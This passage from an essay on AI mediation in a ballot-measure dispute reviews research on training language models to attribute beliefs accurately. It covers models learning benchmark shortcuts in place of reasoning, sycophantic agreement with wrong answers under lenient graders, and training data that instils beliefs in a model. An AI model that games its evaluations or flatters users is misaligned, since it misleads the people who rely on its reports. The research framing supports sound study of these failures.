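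Disputes ended without a deal less often with an AI mediator (47%) than with a human mediator (58%) or no mediator (54%), but these differences could easily be due to chance. The AI mediator, GPT-5, proposed a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. After it spoke, the negativity of sellers' messages fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another language model rated the emotions, and its ratings agreed moderately with people's for anger but hardly at all for sadness and fear.

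Hale and Gratch gave the mediators a list of what each side wanted and how much, so they did not test whether an AI could work this out. They also didn't measure whether it described each side accurately. Somebody could settle the disagreement about the listing by reading a text, as with the one about Measure 4. A trade-off can end such a dispute without changing what either person believes, which is often good enough for a refund. But the voter and her neighbour need to know what the measure does and why the other person disagrees, rather than to strike a deal.

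### A protocol for Measure 4

In the following procedure, the corrections come before the exchange. Nobody has tested the whole procedure, but an earlier study did let people approve an AI's words before anyone else read them. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a divisive political chat an assistant that suggested rewordings, which the person could accept, edit or ignore. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and neither side's policy positions changed.

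1. The voter and her neighbour each write privately what they think Measure 4 does, how they will vote and why. The mediator asks about anything unclear.
2. The mediator breaks each message into separate claims and shows them only to the person who wrote it. The voter's list is: "You believe that Measure 4 will raise your income tax. You read this in a leaflet. You can't afford it. You are worried about the state's debt."
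3. She confirms the first three claims but marks the one about debt "I hadn't thought of that", so the mediator deletes it. The neighbour checks their own list in the same way.
4. The mediator identifies the claims that evidence could settle and shows each person the evidence about their own. The voter reads the part of the ballot text that leaves income tax unchanged. The neighbour, who wrote that the loan would cost the state nothing, reads the official estimate of the interest.
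5. Each person can now revise their list. For every change, the mediator asks whether it had misunderstood them or they have changed their mind. The voter accepts that her tax won't go up, but she will still vote no, because she thinks the schools wasted their last grant. The neighbour accepts that the loan has a cost and will still vote yes.
6. Both approve the final wording of their own views. Only then does the mediator show them to each other.

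The neighbour now reads: "She will vote no because she thinks the schools wasted their last grant." Whether to mention her earlier belief about income tax is up to her. On a separate page, which is identical for both of them, the mediator lists the questions that came up:

| Question | Where it stands |
| --- | --- |
| Does Measure 4 raise income tax? | No. The ballot text leaves it unchanged. |
| Will the state pay interest on the loan? | Yes, according to the official estimate. |
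| Did the schools waste their last grant? | The two disagree. The grant's accounts could help to settle it. |
| Are the repairs worth the borrowing? | The two disagree. This depends partly on what they value, and the mediator takes no side. |

If the voter still believed that her tax would rise, her summary would say so, but the first row of the table would stay the same. Because both sides share one page, the mediator can't give them different facts, which makes it harder for it to side with whoever it is talking to. Either side can challenge a source, and the mediator adds the challenge where both can see it.

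The mediator has to require each person to approve a short list of their own beliefs, because Habermolt's users rarely made corrections when these were optional. Approval takes each person a few minutes, which is reasonable for two neighbours. In a group of 1,000, everyone could still check their own list, and the mediator could then count how many people hold each belief without blending the beliefs into one statement.

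The procedure can't stop people from misrepresenting themselves. The voter might delete a reason that embarrasses her, or invent a more respectable one. The neighbour would then get an inaccurate account of her, but she would have chosen to give it, as she could in any conversation.

If the two of them want a joint statement, the mediator can write one without using the phrase "we believe": "Both accept that Measure 4 leaves income tax alone and that the state will pay interest on the loan. They disagree about whether the schools would spend the money well." The neighbour, who had expected to argue about taxes, can now look for the accounts of the last grant to see how the schools spent it.

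## Can accurate belief attribution be trained?

Accurate belief attribution can be trained in part. Researchers have trained small models to answer questions about characters' beliefs more accurately, to predict what share of a group holds an opinion, and to treat opposing political requests more alike. A mediator needs all of these abilities, but none of these methods rewards a model for describing a person's belief in terms that the person would accept as correct. As a side effect of training, a model can also lose the ability to recognise a view it was trained against, or start to act on a belief it was only supposed to voice.

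### Reinforcement learning on false-belief stories

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and an algorithm makes the higher-scoring answers more probable. Developers have used this method to teach models mathematical reasoning that carries over to new problems. False-belief stories seem well suited to it too, because a program can check the answers.

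Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, tried to train Qwen2.5-7B to attribute beliefs accurately. The model wrote out its reasoning before answering, and earned 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for using the required format. The stories came from Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM, with 900 training examples from each, and they trained a separate model on each combination of the three. They kept two tests out of the training: OpenToM, a benchmark from another research group, and FANToM questions whose answers are lists of names.

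| Test | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hi-ToM, trained on Hi-ToM | 44% | 83% |
| FANToM, trained on FANToM | 27% | 92% |
| ExploreToM, trained on ExploreToM | 58% | 85% |
| OpenToM, never in training | 59% | 57–62% |
| FANToM lists, never in training | 43% | 41–46% |

The models got much better at the kinds of question they had practised but barely improved on others. One especially suspicious result came from a model trained on Hi-ToM questions with one to three layers of belief. After training, it got 73% of the one-layer questions right and 94% of the four-layer questions, which it had never seen. Before training, it had done much worse on the four-layer questions, as one would expect. Sarangi and Salam concluded that the model had found a pattern in the stories that worked better with more layers.

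*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) identified such a pattern in Hi-ToM. The answer is nearly always the place where the object was when the first person named in the question left. If the question is where Anne thinks Bob thinks the apple is, a model can note where the apple was when Anne left and ignore Bob. This rule correctly answers 95% of all questions and 99% of those with three or four layers of belief.

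Zhong and colleagues looked for shortcuts like this in eight benchmarks. They showed a language model some questions with their answers and asked it to suggest simple rules, then turned each rule into a short program and tested it on other questions. A rule counted as a shortcut if it did at least 20 percentage points better than guessing or always giving the most common answer. They also checked whether superficial features, such as the length of an option, revealed the answer. Four benchmarks failed these checks, including all three that Sarangi and Salam had used for training. In ExploreToM, three simple rules about which room or container the story mentions get 91% of the answers right. Evidently, a model that has had the chance to learn such rules can do well on a test that is hard for a model that tries to reason through it.

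They then trained the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, on benchmarks that had passed. For comparison, they also used *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model directly on the right answers, here without any reasoning. The second column below shows results for models trained only on OpenToM's first-order questions. The third shows how models trained on OpenToM did on ToMATO, a test based on conversations.

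| Training | OpenToM | OpenToM, second-order only | ToMATO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46% | 46% | 67.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 83% | 65% | 56.8% |
| Reinforcement learning with reasoning | 89% | 74% | 70.4% |

Reinforcement learning without written reasoning reached only 79% on OpenToM, so the reasoning helped. Changing a detail to reverse the right answer, such as "like" to "dislike", lowered the reasoning model's accuracy by 8 points, compared with 17 for supervised fine-tuning.

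### Why the two studies disagree

Model size can't explain the different conclusions, since both studies used the same size. The data probably explains much of the difference. When Zhong and colleagues applied their method to ExploreToM, the model's score on that benchmark rose from 62% to 94%, but its score on Hi-ToM fell from 44% to 35%. The method had worked well on other data, but here it produced the same failure that Sarangi and Salam found.

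The results also disagree less than the papers' titles suggest. Sarangi and Salam's best model gained 2.6 points on OpenToM, which they counted as no significant improvement. Zhong and colleagues' model gained 2.9 points on ToMATO, which they counted as generalisation. Their model also gained 9 points on ExploreToM, but they had rejected that benchmark because it could be solved with shortcuts. The large gains came when the training and test questions were from the same benchmark.

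Zhong and colleagues also trained on about three times as many examples from OpenToM as Sarangi and Salam used from any one benchmark, and their learning rate was 40 times as high, so each example could change the model more. A fairer comparison would train one model on ExploreToM and another on OpenToM with identical settings, then test both on ToMATO. Removing shortcuts probably lets a small model learn something useful about a family of stories, but so far there is little evidence that it learns a general ability to attribute beliefs.

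In about half of the remaining mistakes that Zhong and colleagues examined, the model mixed up whose belief, or which object, the question was about. For example, it might report what Bob thinks when the question was what Anne thinks Bob thinks. An extra reward for getting these roles right raised the OpenToM score only from 89.1% to 90.6%. The same idea could still be useful for a mediator, which must never attribute the neighbour's view to the voter.

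### Rewarding political balance

No program can check a description of the voter in the way that it checks an answer about an apple. Methods for political fairness therefore use another model as the judge. Phan and colleagues, whose list of slanting techniques came up earlier, also developed Political Consistency Training, a form of reinforcement learning. It works as follows:

1. For each topic, Gemini 3.1 Pro writes one left-leaning answer and one right-leaning answer, called anchors.
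2. The model in training, Qwen3-14B, writes its own answer.
3. Gemini compares this answer with the anchors and places it on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right). An answer in the middle earns the highest reward.
4. Gemini also rates how helpful the answer is. The algorithm multiplies the two rewards, so a useless answer earns nothing however balanced it is.
5. On a separate set of prompts, the reward depends only on helpfulness.

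Phan and colleagues use both sets of prompts because a model rewarded only for balance can hedge or refuse everything, while a model rewarded only for helpfulness can argue enthusiastically for whatever the user asks, with different standards for each side.

With about 1,000 prompts, the method raised Qwen's score for treating the two sides alike from 21% to 62%, and its helpfulness score from 52% to 95%. Grok 4.1 Fast, the best commercial model in the comparison, scored 47% and 88%. GPT-5.5, a different model from the grader used in training, graded these answers, so Qwen had not simply learned to produce what its training grader rewarded. On Anthropic's paired-prompt test, which Phan and colleagues had not used for training, Qwen rose from 82% to 98%.

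None of this rewards accuracy about what people believe, because the judge never compares an answer with what any real person thinks. Suppose the left-leaning anchor contains the claim that Measure 4 costs taxpayers nothing, and the right-leaning one that it raises income tax. An answer halfway between them might be that the measure "could have some effect on taxes", which is neither what the ballot text provides nor what the voter believes. This answer might score lower on helpfulness because it is vague, but not because it misrepresents the voter. The midpoint also depends on the anchors, so if one is a mild version of its side's view and the other is extreme, the "balanced" answer will lean towards the extreme one. Phan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and have not tested anchors written by people.

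### Telling the model who is grading

Training feedback is often biased in ways that developers know about but can't remove. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that describes the bias to the model during training. When people use the model, it is given a description of an ideal evaluator instead, in the hope that it will adjust its behaviour to suit.

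In their political experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote articles from four points of view, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on these articles, with a label in each prompt naming the point of view. They then tested the model with the label "UNBIASED", which it had never seen in training. These are its scores on Anthropic's paired-prompt test:

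| Training | Even-handedness |
| --- | --- |
| Slanted articles, no labels | 49.8% |
| Slanted articles, labels shuffled at random | 49.4% |
| Slanted articles, correct labels | 64.8% |
| None | 82.0% |

The correct labels restored about half of the even-handedness that the model lost when trained on slanted articles. The untrained model still did best, although it refused requests more often. The method might therefore help a developer who has only slanted text to train on, but a developer whose model is already balanced would do better not to train it this way. Harris and colleagues call the results directional because the grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, is closely related to the model that wrote the articles.

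Their other experiment concerned sycophancy. Qwen2.5-7B had to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. Correcting a wrong answer always earned 1 point, while agreeing with one earned s points. The value of s represented how easily the evaluator was swayed and varied between 0.5 and 1.5. If s is spread evenly over this range, a model that isn't given its value can earn as much by always agreeing as by doing the sums. Given the value, it can learn to correct the user when s is low. After training, Harris and colleagues told the model that the evaluator couldn't be swayed at all. It then accepted 22% of wrong answers on average, compared with 48% for a model trained without labels.

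The method worked well in six of the nine training runs behind that average and failed in the other three. The political experiment tested only whether the model treated both sides alike. The arithmetic experiment tested accuracy, but on sums rather than anyone's beliefs. A mediator might need both equal treatment and accuracy, since it shouldn't change the facts it reports or its description of the neighbour to please the voter.

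### Survey answers as a training signal

Survey training does reward accuracy about holders. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, fine-tuned four models on 3,229 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Each prompt named one of 22 American groups, such as Republicans or people in the South, and the model had to predict what share of the group chose each answer. The loss, which training tries to reduce, was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

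loss = Σ p × log(p / q),

where p is the real share that chose an answer, q is the predicted share, and the sum is over all the answers. The loss is zero only when every prediction is right. Suppose again that 40% of Measure 4's opponents agree that the state wastes most of what it spends on schools. With natural logarithms, a prediction of 70% has a loss of 0.19, a prediction of 10% has a loss of 0.31, and a prediction of 1% has a loss of 1.18. The penalty is heaviest for nearly ruling out an opinion that many people hold.

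Some earlier methods instead trained models on each group's most popular answer. On this question, 60% of opponents don't think the state wastes the money, so a model trained this way would learn that none of them think so. This would make the group seem unanimous, a mistake models already tend to make.

The researchers measured error by how much of the predicted distribution they would have to move along the answer scale, and how far, to match the real one. On questions about topics absent from the training data, Llama 3 70B's average error was 0.138 with the best prompt and 0.094 after fine-tuning. Guessing that every answer is equally popular gives an error of 0.178, and two samples of respondents from the same survey differ by about 0.031. If that 0.031 is treated as unavoidable, fine-tuning removed about two-fifths of the avoidable error left by the best prompt.

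Training also made the errors more equal across groups. In Llama 2 7B, the error for Republicans fell from 0.196 to 0.105 and the error for Democrats from 0.172 to 0.099. The improvement was about as large for age groups that were not in the training data, and it also appeared on the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. A quarter of the training data produced about three-quarters of the improvement. These models are old by 2026 standards, and much stronger ones may improve less.

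Survey training has side effects too. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) found that training a 1-billion-parameter model on surveys also made it better at predicting answers to new survey questions, and the benefit to other topics depended on how closely they were related to the training topics. But when Jo trained the same model on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, it lost its ability to write creatively. A mediator has to write clearly as well as predict percentages, so a developer might keep the survey model separate and have the mediator query it.

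The bigger limitation is that a survey model can only choose among answers a pollster wrote. It could learn that 50% of opponents believe Measure 4 raises income tax, but not that a particular voter read this in a leaflet.

### Losing sight of the other side

Most post-training teaches a model how to answer in its own voice. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) found in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that training a model to favour one view can make it worse at identifying the opposite view. They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers. For example, one answer might favour individual choice and the other the interests of the group. They trained models to prefer one side, then asked them which answer they would give by default, which they would give if told to adopt a particular side's principle, and which answer expressed that principle.

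The models soon chose the trained side by default, as intended. With more training, they also became worse at adopting the other side's principle when told to, and at recognising which answer fitted it. When a model failed to adopt a view, it usually also failed to recognise which answer fitted that view, so few of the failures looked like refusals.

A small preference among human raters can become a strong one in this way. In a standard form of preference training, if the answers on one side always earn Δ more reward than those on the other, then

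odds after = odds before × exp(βΔ),

where the odds are those of answering with the favoured side, and β measures how hard the training pushes. Suppose the model starts at even odds and Δ is 0.1. When β is 10, it chooses the favoured side 73% of the time. When β is 50, it does so more than 99% of the time.

The recognition result may understate how well the models understood the other side. A model got credit only if it matched the right answer to both sides' principles, so one that habitually chose the trained side's answer would score zero even if it still understood the other side. Some models that failed the multiple-choice test could still argue for the opposing view in their own words, although this ability also declined with further training.

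Llama 3.1's ability to recognise the other side's view and its ability to adopt that view had both fallen nearly to zero. A little training on recognition questions alone raised both above 90% on new questions, while the model mostly kept its own default view. The questions were worded similarly, which may have helped. Still, the result is encouraging for a mediator because it suggests that a developer can train a model to recognise a view without training it to hold that view.

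### What lies behind a neutral answer

A model can give neutral answers and still contain a detailed picture of how each party talks. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training, using a partisan direction that Tam had previously found in the model's activations. Tam gave both versions 84 unfinished sentences. When the text began "The Heritage Foundation promotes", the base version continued in the organisation's own voice, with "the principles of free enterprise, limited government". The post-trained version explained that the Foundation is a conservative think tank and listed what it promotes.

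This change looks a lot like learning to attribute beliefs. Both versions apparently encode the Foundation's position, but only the second presents it as someone else's.

Before post-training, the 84 sentences spread over a range more than four times as wide along the partisan direction as they did afterward. Tam also identified five activation patterns that correspond to recognisable political messages, such as attacks on Joe Biden. They appeared occasionally in the earlier version and never in the post-trained one. When Tam artificially added two of these patterns, the earlier version produced partisan text, while the post-trained version stayed balanced. But in previous experiments, Tam had made the post-trained version partisan by pushing it along the whole partisan direction. Tam concludes that post-training left the partisan structure in place but disconnected it from the model's output.

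The study covers one small model from 2024. Tam found the direction using the post-trained version, so the earlier version's scores on it are hard to interpret. Some of the remaining structure is also useful, because a model without any knowledge of how opponents of a tax talk could not describe them. However, a long conversation with an obvious partisan could push the model in the same direction as the artificial steering did, a risk Tam raises but doesn't test. Developers should therefore check for neutrality after such conversations as well as in replies to single questions.

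### When voicing a belief instils it

To describe beliefs well, a model needs examples of people expressing them. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, show that such examples can change more than a model's style. They wrote reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, from the point of view of someone who believed they were worthless, unlovable or incapable, or who believed the opposite of one of these. The reactions almost never named the belief. They trained ten open-weight models on one belief at a time, using about 340 reactions for each.

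They then gave the models situations with six possible replies, one for each belief. The questions covered things the training had not, such as how the person would explain an event or cope with it. Before training, the models chose any given belief 17% of the time on average. Afterwards, they chose the trained belief 31–41% of the time.

The models' behaviour on unrelated tasks changed too. Models trained on reactions from an "incapable" person could answer as many factual questions correctly as those trained on reactions from a "capable" one. But when "I don't know" was an option, the first group chose it about three to six times as often on questions that both groups could answer correctly.

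Attribution only partly prevented this, which is the most worrying result for a mediator. When the researchers presented the same reactions as another person's ("Sam thought: ..."), 75–81% of the effect remained in the three models tested. When they presented them as examples on a therapy worksheet, 51–61% remained. The models' judgements about Sam changed slightly more than their judgements about themselves, so they did connect the belief with Sam to some extent. In Harris and colleagues' political experiment, correct labels also recovered only about half of the lost even-handedness.

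These results don't show that a model trained to describe opponents of Measure 4 would come to believe that it raises income tax. No ballot text contradicts a belief such as "I am incapable", and the models read hundreds of reactions that all came from the same belief. When Wu and colleagues mixed in reactions from a second belief, the effect weakened. A mediator's training data would include many people who disagree, and could include the correct facts alongside their opinions. Nobody seems to have tested whether that is enough to keep a model from adopting the beliefs it describes.

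The risk remains without training. When Wu and colleagues described the belief in the prompt instead, the models' choices also moved towards it, by 7–21 percentage points with the most effective prompt. If a mediator role-plays the voter to work out what she thinks, it should probably answer factual questions in a separate conversation.

Training on data with no explicit politics may still affect a model's political answers. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) trained "southern" and "coastal" versions of a model on preferences about sports teams, then asked them nine political questions. Some answers were far from the original model's, but not always in the expected direction. In one answer, a coastal version rated its support for abortion at 0 out of 9. Such answers were selected because they were extreme, so they don't show how often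 answers like these occur.

### An objective with three parts

The objective below is a synthesis of these methods, and nobody has trained a model on it. It rewards a system for three things:

- *Accuracy about holders* (a): its account agrees with a survey of the group or with the verdict of the person it describes.
- *Accuracy about the facts* (f): its own answer about the facts stays correct, whatever belief it has just described.
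- *Consistency* (c): it gives the same account whoever asks.

Suppose that 50% of Measure 4's opponents believe it raises income tax, and that the ballot text rules this out, so the right probability is 0%. An opponent and a supporter each ask the system how many opponents believe in the tax rise, and how likely the tax rise is. Let a be 1 minus the average error in the first answer, f be 1 minus the average error in the second, and c be 1 minus the average difference between what the system tells the two people. The total reward is a × f × c. Here is what could happen if a developer trained the system on only one part:

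| Rewarded part | Opponents who believe it (told to opponent / supporter) | Chance of a tax rise (told to opponent / supporter) | a | f | c | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holders only | 50% / 50% | 40% / 0% | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Facts only | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Consistency only | 90% / 90% | 50% / 50% | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.30 |
| All three | 50% / 50% | 0% / 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

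The system in the first row describes opponents perfectly but lets them believe they may be right. The second system makes the egocentric error. The third is wrong about everything in the same way for everyone. Each scores perfectly on the part it was trained on, so a developer who measured only that part would not notice the problem.

Multiplying the parts, as Phan and colleagues do with two of their rewards, prevents a system from making up for failure on one part by doing well on the others. Averaging them instead would give the second system a score of 0.83, even though it predicts no opponent holds a belief that half of them hold.

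Consistency adds nothing on these two questions, because the correct answers are the same for both people. It is meant for questions without an answer key, such as whether the borrowing is wise. Without it, a system could lean towards each person's view of the borrowing and still get full marks for a and f. Consistency should apply to the content of the answers, not their wording, since a tax lawyer and a teenager may need different explanations.

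Rewarding a system for never changing its answer would preserve any mistake it started with, and training it to resist users can also make it ignore good sources. The developer should therefore check the system's answers against the ballot text and include some training conversations in which a user or document corrects a real error.

For individuals, the reward for the first part should come from the voter's claim-by-claim corrections rather than her general approval, which could teach the system to flatter her. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) examines what could happen on a larger scale, using synthetic feedback based on survey answers from Democrats and Republicans. Its title suggests that models that learn from politically divided users could become divided too.

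A system could also learn shortcuts to this objective, so the developer should keep several tests out of the training:

- *New surveys.* *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) uses 250 questions from polls in nine countries, all conducted after developers had trained the models it tests. The models can't have memorised the results.
- *Simple rules.* The developer can audit the training data as Zhong and colleagues did. If "opponents believe whatever their leaflet claims" predicts most of the answers, the data doesn't teach the system to listen to individuals.
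- *Small changes to the evidence.* If the voter has read the ballot text and understood it, the system should stop attributing the mistake to her. Some of the test cases should also involve people who were right all along.
- *Neighbouring facts.* The forum post *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* asks whether implanting one false belief in a model also changes related ones. After learning to describe the voter, a system might still answer correctly about Measure 4 but begin to overestimate what other school measures cost.
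- *Unrelated political questions.* *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) gives fine-tuned models questionnaires written by people, including one in German about another country's party system. A shift on these would suggest that training had changed the system's general outlook.
- *Recognising both sides.* Dierking and colleagues' test would show whether the system can still tell which answer each side would give.

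The developer should repeat the tests at intervals during training. In Sarangi and Salam's study, scores on the practised benchmarks kept rising while scores on the others stayed flat. To someone who checked only the practised benchmarks, this would have looked like steady progress.
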